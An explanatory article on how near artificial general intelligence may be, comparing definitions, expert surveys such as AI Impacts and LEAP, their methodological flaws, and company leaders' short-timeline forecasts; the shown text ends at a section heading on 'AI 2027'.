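# Is AGI Near? What AI Researchers Think, and What It Means for Preparation, Openness and Regulation

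## What the question means and who is being asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, unlike narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, cites a 1997 definition written in the context of international security. It covered systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. For years, people who worked towards such systems were outsiders in AI research. Today several large companies say AGI is their goal, and the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

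AI researchers disagree about how near AGI is. Some expect it within a few years, some within decades, and others think the date matters less than how quickly firms and public bodies adopt AI. Since September 2026 there has also been a dispute about whether AGI is already here. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's GPT-6 Astra model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the researchers' association AGI Society, noted that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

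### Three definitions of AGI

AGI is hard to define partly because the term mixes breadth with level of ability. The science journalist George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) were broad but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks breadth is enough, and on that view AGI arrived several years ago. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks today's models do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet to learn. Other proposals use a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

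Forecasts need something more exact. Three definitions with well-known forecasts attached to them show how much turns on the wording.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible rather than what anyone would adopt. This definition is stricter than those in older surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey in the same series, started from a definition under which a machine had only to do most professions as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also uses HLMI, but for "human-level"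 machine intelligence, meaning machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, so the dates that two papers give for HLMI may refer to different things.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing group of 339 experts, known as LEAP, who make forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers a survey from April and May 2026, gives the panel's test for AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists, so their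 answers depend partly on how they expect other panelists to judge it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use every tool available to a person working remotely, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A shorter definition, in Anthropic's AI policy recommendations to the White House, omits the copies and the speed and requires the system only to match Nobel laureates.

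| | HLMI | LEAP's AGI | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, with no exemption for physical work | Non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Intellectual work in most fields, and whatever a person can do through a computer |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks | Nobel Prize level or above |
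| Cost | Below human cost | At most five times human cost | No limit stated |
| Must it be on sale? | No | Yes | No |

Suppose a system can prove new theorems, write large programs and reason about biology and engineering as well as leading scientists do. It can work on a proof alone for a week. But when it does an office administrator's job for a week (matching invoices to orders, following up with a supplier, rearranging a meeting after two people drop out), about half the time it loses track of what it is doing and does the work badly.

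This system is not HLMI, because a single kind of task that people do better rules it out. It also fails LEAP's test, because office administration is a non-physical occupation and brilliance in mathematics cannot make up for failing at it. But it arguably meets the version of the "powerful AI" definition that Anthropic sent to the White House, which requires Nobel-level ability in most disciplines and sustained independent work on complex problems. Amodei's longer text is stricter, requiring the system to exceed the most capable humans at everything it does through a computer.

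Conversely, a dependable system that beats nine in ten professionals at every desk job, but never has an original scientific idea and costs three times a human salary, would pass LEAP's test and fail the other two. So the definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest, and switching from one to another may move a forecast earlier or later, sometimes by decades. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

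Some existing systems resemble the imagined one. The AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra as scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of automated work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 72.6% on a set of computer-use tasks that took the model about 40 minutes each. These figures show that the model's abilities are uneven, but not by how much, because percentages from different benchmarks are not on the same scale.

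As of December 2026, the strongest public model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to the index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Models at this level write software, operate computers and carry out long tasks as agents, and AI systems have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. METR measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The models are weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom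 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Everyday work is also messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its internal work.

### What a timeline is

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. A considered forecast spreads probability over many years, though people often give just one year. This spread can be written as F(t), the chance that AGI has arrived by year t. F(t) never falls as t increases, and it may level off below 100% because AGI may never arrive. The median forecast is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

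Suppose Ana gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060, while Ben gives it a 50% chance by 2035. Both can truthfully say "we could have AGI by 2035." Ana can also say "AGI is probably decades away" without changing her estimates. A listener who doesn't hear the probabilities may think that Ana and Ben agree, or that Ana is contradicting herself.

In late 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called 2026 the earliest date for powerful AI, though not necessarily the most likely one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The company later told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Someone quoting "Anthropic says 2026" could therefore mean either the earliest date or the expected one.

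A forecast is more complete when it gives several percentiles. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th percentile of around 40. Readers can use these percentiles to judge how surprised Cotra would be by a result of 12 or 60 hours.

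Surveys build their curves from similar points. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a news report could quote either year from the same forecast. The average also doesn't show why the curve is wide. Most researchers may be unsure, confident groups may disagree with each other, or some of both.

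The way the question is asked also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of HLMI by given years, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, and their combined answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

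LEAP's forecast has a further catch. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The dates that follow are conditional on that happening: 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. To get the plain chance of AGI by 2050, one has to multiply:

F(2050) ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes as likely as not sometime between 2050 and 2065. This estimate is rough because it multiplies one panel median by another, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is still a stronger statement than the panel made.

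### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has a track record in predicting AGI, and the people journalists call experts know quite different things. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, examines several groups and finds none of them especially reliable.

Researchers and executives at AI companies see the next generation of models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. But they also have money to raise and products to sell, and people who doubt that AGI is possible seldom work on building it.

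Academic researchers have less of a stake in the answer, and surveys of published authors reach far more people than the handful of executives who give interviews, though they also include company staff who publish papers. But expertise in one kind of algorithm does not make a person good at judging where the whole field will be in 2040. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their own respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

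Forecasters have the opposite profile. Superforecasters have proven records in past tournaments, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to predicting a new technology decades ahead. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, seems to attract people with an unusual interest in AI. Its AGI question has its own definition problem, because it requires a system to have general robotic abilities but not to work independently for long. The imagined mathematician from earlier might pass if it had a good enough robot body, even if it were very bad at office work.

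Safety specialists study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many follow capabilities closely because their work depends on it; Cotra, for example, works at METR. They are also a self-selected group, since people who expect powerful and dangerous AI soon have more reason than others to enter the field.

Policy specialists know how long it takes to pass a law or staff an agency, and what a regulator can enforce. They mostly have to rely on other people's forecasts of when AGI might arrive. Their knowledge is more useful on the question of what governments should do.

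LEAP combines several of these groups in one panel of computer scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. It reports superforecasters separately. In any survey of "experts", a different mix of groups could give a different year.

### Date, danger and policy

"AGI is near", "AGI is dangerous" and "governments must act" answer separate questions, though public debate tends to treat them as one opinion. When AGI will arrive is a matter of technical and economic forecasting. How dangerous it would be depends on how the systems behave, who controls them and what protections exist by then. What to do about it depends on both of those answers, and on what a measure costs, whether it would work and how much risk people are willing to accept.

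People can agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about its risks and how to regulate it. Amodei thinks there is a strong chance of powerful AI within a few years and regards the risks as serious, but he rejects the argument that AI systems will inevitably turn on people. He favours limited rules for now, and stronger ones if the evidence supports them. Someone with the same timeline could want a ban, or no new rules at all.

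A person can also worry about the dangers of AI without knowing when AGI will arrive. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised the views of participants who broadly agreed that increasingly capable AI could threaten economies, national security and global stability, even though timelines are uncertain and the concept of AGI is contested. They thought the risks grow as systems gain autonomy and reasoning ability, rather than appearing at a single milestone. Even if AGI arrived years ago, as Agüera y Arcas holds, the questions about danger and policy remain open.

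The questions do affect one another, mainly because preparation takes time. If a safeguard takes eight years to set up, a government would need to start in 2027 to have it working by 2035. Ana, with her 10%, and Ben, with his 50%, might both support starting if the safeguard is cheap and the harm it prevents is grave, or both oppose it if it is expensive and may not work.

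## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led four surveys of published AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The report on the first was the sixteenth most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to Grace's *FAQ* (2025). Other teams have since asked different groups different questions. The predicted dates differ by decades, and a good part of the difference comes from who answered and how the questions were worded.

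### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is the largest round of the survey with published results. AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published the previous year at six leading venues (five conferences and a journal), using 18,459 working addresses. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round covered only two of the conferences and drew 738 people.

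Grace and colleagues combined the answers into the dates below. Each is the year by which the respondents, taken together, gave the event a 50% chance.

| Survey round | High-level machine intelligence (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The HLMI forecast hardly changed for six years. Then, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. The year by which HLMI was given a 10% chance changed much less, from 2029 to 2027.

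The expected dates for HLMI and full automation moved 13 and 48 years earlier, but both waits shrank by about a third, from 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from about 142 to 93 for full automation. Researchers in both rounds also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, most of them less than ten years away, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. A modest change of mind about the speed of progress can move a distant date by decades, so the size of the jump in the table is not a good measure of how much opinion changed.

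The direction of the change, toward earlier dates, is more certain. Respondents from the four added venues answered much like those from the original two, so the wider sample does not explain it. Both ways of asking about HLMI also gave shorter waits in 2023 (34 and 17 years) than the 37 years they gave when combined in 2022.

Individual opinions are less steady than the averages suggest. In 2019 another team surveyed machine-learning researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress*. People new to the survey gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, close to the HLMI dates from 2016 and 2022. But the team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

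In October 2025 Grace described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", but in May 2026 AI Impacts still had no post on its blog reporting them. The newest forecasts in the series therefore date from October 2023.

AI Impacts also asked the 2023 respondents what they expected to follow HLMI. It presented 299 of them with the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 47% thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest gave it about even odds. Among respondents overall, 68% thought good long-run outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. When asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power,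 respondents gave a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Most respondents (70%) wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

### Every task, but not every job

The weakest point of the AI Impacts dates is the gap in the table's last column. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything a nurse or an electrician does at work, and so they can do those jobs. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. In the notation of the previous section, for any year t:

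F(t) for every occupation ≥ F(t) for every task

Based on the 2023 figures, the chance of full automation by 2047 should be at least 50%, but the combined forecast does not reach 50% until 2116.

No individual researcher necessarily made this mistake, because AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the HLMI question and a separate 774 to the full-automation question. That makes the gap harder to dismiss as carelessness. Two groups picked at random from the same pool should hold similar views on average, so something in the questions must have caused the difference in their answers.

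Grace and colleagues say they do not know what it was, but they point to two differences. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or an economic collapse therefore had to ignore it when answering about tasks, but could allow for it when answering about occupations. This can explain some of the 69-year gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely.

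The other difference is that respondents asked about full automation had first considered specific occupations. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. They therefore had a difficult case in mind when they reached the main question. Respondents who got the HLMI question hadn't gone through these steps, and many of them may have read "every task" and pictured an ordinary task, even though the definition depends on the hardest one.

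The way the answers were analysed may add to the distance. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and merging the curves both involve judgment. For example, a researcher might give full automation a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50, without saying when the chance reaches 50%. That year is then read off the fitted curve and depends largely on the curve's shape. The 50% date for full automation was 93 years ahead, but the fixed years in the survey usually went no further than 50, so the date must partly reflect the shape of the curves. The type of curve that Grace and colleagues used (a gamma distribution) also climbs towards 100% in every case, so it cannot represent a researcher who thinks there is a real chance that full automation will never happen.

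The same survey provides a third estimate. Respondents said what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation.

Neither figure is clearly more trustworthy. The respondents who estimated a date for full automation had first thought about particular jobs, which is usually a good habit in forecasting. But the exercise also steered them towards the job they thought would be hardest to automate. The survey does not justify quoting only 2047 or only 2116.

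### LEAP's forecasts

The most recent survey to give dates is the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 are close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. LEAP's date is conditional, and without the condition the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. LEAP's AGI is also easier to achieve than HLMI in most respects, particularly because it excludes physical work. LEAP's experts were therefore more cautious than the 2023 researchers, even though they were forecasting a less demanding machine and were surveyed two and a half years later. Part of the reason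 may be that their AGI has to be on sale and convince a majority of the panel, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may look at the problem differently from people who train models.

The panel has raised its estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040. Members rated this in the first wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth, using a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts in the eighth wave gave level 10 an 11% chance. They may still be raising their forecasts too slowly, since LEAP experts substantially underestimated near-term progress on a hard coding benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's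 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

Even a panel with good forecasters and careful definitions can produce a misleading headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. It would be remarkable if a broad panel believed that this had a 23% chance of happening within about five years.

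*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the panel had answered a different question. Each member predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best matched what had happened. titotal made the same objection in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

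Suppose Carla is certain that progress by 2030 will be mixed, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid while the rest choose something slower. Dev thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. If Dev reports an average, both enter 23%, even though Carla thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid and Dev thinks that has a 23% chance. The institute has since corrected its wording to say that the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That is a legitimate forecast, but nobody can convert it into a probability that the scenario will come true.

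A commenter on titotal's post raised a second problem. The baseline scenario already assumed faster progress than several other forecasts, including those on Metaculus, and panelists may have taken it as a sensible starting point and adjusted from there. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids both problems because it asks for the probability of a defined event, although that event is still a vote by the panel.

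### Surveys about methods, worries and pace

Some surveys of researchers do not ask for a date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published one in March 2025 with 475 respondents. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) includes its results in a review of earlier surveys. Of the AAAI respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Given a choice of priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

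The 76% figure shows that in early 2025 most of these researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. People often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away, but the respondents didn't say that. A researcher can doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect someone to find the missing idea within three years. Another might think that scaling would eventually work but that the money will run out first. The figure also depends on what each respondent counted as a "current approach".

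O'Donovan and colleagues ran a larger survey. Their paper is from March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between 2020 and early 2024, including scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. It analysed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team did not define AGI, and respondents could agree that it is inevitable whether they expected it in five years or five hundred.

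The survey's best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories, and only 3.4% fell under existential risk. The paper presents this as a corrective to a public debate in which a few prominent people talk about extinction. The result is good evidence that most AI researchers worry most about something else. But the answers varied widely, and even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Another 4.0% fell under a separate category, "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control. Some readers would count those answers as concern about the same danger.

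The 3.4% is also consistent with the median of 5% that AI Impacts found for the chance of extinction or something similar, because one survey measured what comes to mind first and the other measured a probability. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending human control of the future, and is certain to fill the next election with fake videos, might well write "fake videos" when asked for one worry.

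The answers varied with beliefs about AGI. Among researchers who consider it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not. The first group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

AI researchers' views on the pace of development may have shifted recently. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

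The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the rise from 35% to more than half in three years may not reflect a large change in opinion. The 2023 question concerned AI progress as a whole, not just the most advanced models, and did not offer stopping as an option. Respondents also had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes a common reason for opposing a slowdown, the fear that rivals will carry on. A sample with more safety researchers, or more company staff, could also produce a different majority without anyone changing their mind.

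### Who gets asked and who replies

A survey's results can represent only the group of people it was sent to. AI Impacts contacted people with papers at competitive venues. O'Donovan and colleagues used a broader list that includes many people who apply AI in other fields. AAAI's respondents belong to a society whose members work on many kinds of AI besides large language models. All three groups can reasonably be called AI researchers, but there is no reason to expect them to give the same answer.

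*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can affect a survey's results. Its respondents came from an event about existential risk, and they expect AGI much sooner than people in the broad samples do. Safety specialists are a self-selected group, and many of them are in the sample partly because they expect AGI early, though that does not make them wrong. The sample was narrow even for the safety field. In the discussion under the results, a commenter named groups with a different outlook, including people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI, and the campaign group Pause AI. The organiser replied that the main lesson was how widely the leaders' views ranged.

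Most people invited to these surveys don't reply, including 85% of those invited to the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The replies they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations. Such low rates are common in large surveys of specialists, and they don't bias the results if the people who reply think like the people who don't. But if interest in AGI makes someone more likely to reply, the bias can be large. For example, if researchers who think AGI is inevitable were twice as likely as the others to answer O'Donovan and colleagues, the true share who think so would be about 34%, not 51%.

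Grace took several steps against this problem. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and the payment gave people with no strong opinions a reason to take part. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so that figure was not the result of having too many respondents who were already worried about the subject.

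This check covers the risk figures but not the dates. The only evidence on the dates is indirect, and it suggests that a perfectly balanced sample might have given a slightly earlier year. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate, and in all three rounds they expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate. Grace reports that seniority made little difference to opinions about extremely bad outcomes, but this finding does not cover dates.

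Some critics object to the questions more than to the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, which may influence what it asks. Several of the 2023 questions begin with an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. This is a normal way to ask about consequences, but those questions give researchers who doubt the premise no way to say so.

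Grace accepts much of the criticism about reliability. Grace writes that the predictions vary so widely that they must be fairly inaccurate on average, and that the results are rough estimates that call for closer study. But policy decisions depend on guesses about the future anyway, and Grace thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This defence is only partly persuasive for the dates. A group average can be more accurate than its members when their errors cancel out, but the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations shows an error that did not cancel out across thousands of respondents, because the wording pushed all of them the same way. The defence works better for the finding that many researchers take extreme risks seriously, which held up across four wordings.

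### What "mainstream" can mean here

The closest thing to a mainstream forecast for AGI is a range of years. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047. In 2026, LEAP's experts put the even chance for their version of AGI somewhere between 2050 and 2065, after including the possibility that it never arrives. A median forecast in the middle decades of the century is therefore close to the centre of both groups. For the automation of every occupation, a forecast of 2116 would be just as typical.

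A person who thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2030 expects it much sooner than the median respondent in every broad sample, but is not alone. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI, a very demanding standard, by 2027. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts, so most of the panel's members do not hold the median view. Confidence that AGI will not arrive this century is also a minority view, at least in LEAP, where the median expert puts the chance of that at 20%.

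In early 2025, it was mainstream to doubt that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Among published researchers, it is mainstream to give a disaster on the scale of extinction a chance of a few per cent or more and to want more safety research, though naming extinction as one's greatest worry about AI is not mainstream.

The AI Impacts, O'Donovan and AAAI results also predate the models of 2026, and LEAP, the one recent source of forecast dates, surveys a mixed panel rather than AI researchers as a group. Someone who says in December 2026 that "most AI researchers think AGI is decades away" is describing what they thought in 2023, based on one reading of a question that drew two very different answers.

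## The case that AGI is a few years away

The median forecast in the surveys is that AGI will arrive around the middle of the century. The heads of the leading AI companies expect it much sooner, as do some forecasters outside those companies. They argue that more computing power and better training have made AI steadily more capable, that the gains now extend to long, open-ended work, and that computing power and investment can keep growing for some years. They also argue that AI is improving fastest at coding and research, the skills AI companies need for further progress.

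### The argument step by step

The claim of steady gains rests on what researchers call scaling laws. Amodei, whose co-founders at Anthropic helped to document them, writes that with more computing power and training tasks, AI gets "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the pattern has held for over a decade, and that models could hardly program four years earlier but now write most of the code at the leading AI firms. Amodei thinks powerful AI is likely if the pattern holds for another year or two. This is strong evidence about the skills researchers can measure, but weaker evidence about skills that have few good tests, such as choosing which research question is worth asking.

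High scores would not amount to AGI if models could only answer questions. People with short timelines therefore put a lot of weight on agents, which work on a task for hours without help, and on METR's time horizons, which have lengthened quickly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made one of the bolder forecasts of 2026. It predicted that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person years or even decades, as long as the result is easy to check and the task needs few new ideas. It forecast a 90% success rate only for tasks that take a person hours or days, so a model that can finish an enormous job could still be unreliable at routine work.

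Customer spending offers evidence of AI's usefulness that benchmarks can't. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks this spending closely. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That revenue suggests companies find the tool useful in practice, though it might save them time without coming close to replacing anyone.

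80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it would grow about 35-fold in three years. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow this growth, but a shortage that began in 2032 would come too late to affect the argument, which depends on only a few more years of growth.

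The step that turns steady progress into a near date is the one about coding and research. If AI can do the work of the people who build AI, companies gain a workforce they can copy, and progress may speed up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offer a simple way to estimate when AI will take over the coding. Let u be today's "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that u − 1, the extra speed, doubles every d months. The number of months until uplift reaches a target U is then:

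t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. On those figures, uplift would reach the target in 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months, in May 2028.

The projected date depends little on today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR considers this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting the projection at 1.2 delays the date by only a year, to spring 2029. The doubling time matters more. If each doubling takes ten months, the date moves to early 2030, and if the growth stalls, the date may never come.

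Other versions of the calculation are even more sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, the setting for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could by itself move the forecast date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people with long timelines mostly dispute the last step in the argument, in which a superhuman AI researcher soon leads to an AI that beats experts in every field. They think this step requires data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. People with short timelines reply that an automated researcher would quickly find ways for AI to learn from less data. Neither side has direct evidence, since nobody has yet built an AI that can replace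 human AI researchers.

### What company leaders predict

Anthropic's forecast is the most specific, but its wording has varied. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, compares the versions. Amodei's 2024 essay named 2026 only as the earliest date. In March 2025, Anthropic's blog post about its recommendations to the White House said "we expect" AGI in late 2026 or early 2027. The recommendations themselves said it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" but "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

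Amodei has since given less specific dates. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. His June essay mentions a "year or two" of further scaling, which suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The early end of his range is now at least half a year later than the 2026 date he first gave.

OpenAI's president says the AGI era has begun. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in late 2025 that the company's internal goal was to automate AI research by March 2028, and warned that the dates might be quite wrong. This is not quite a forecast, since a company may set a goal it expects to miss, and automated AI research is a narrower milestone than Amodei's powerful AI. The two OpenAI statements are compatible only if "AGI" means something less than a system that can replace the company's own researchers.

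Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has a demanding definition of AGI, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. His forecast has shortened over the year, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June he said three to five years, give or take one. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports the same forecast.

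### The date in "AI 2027"

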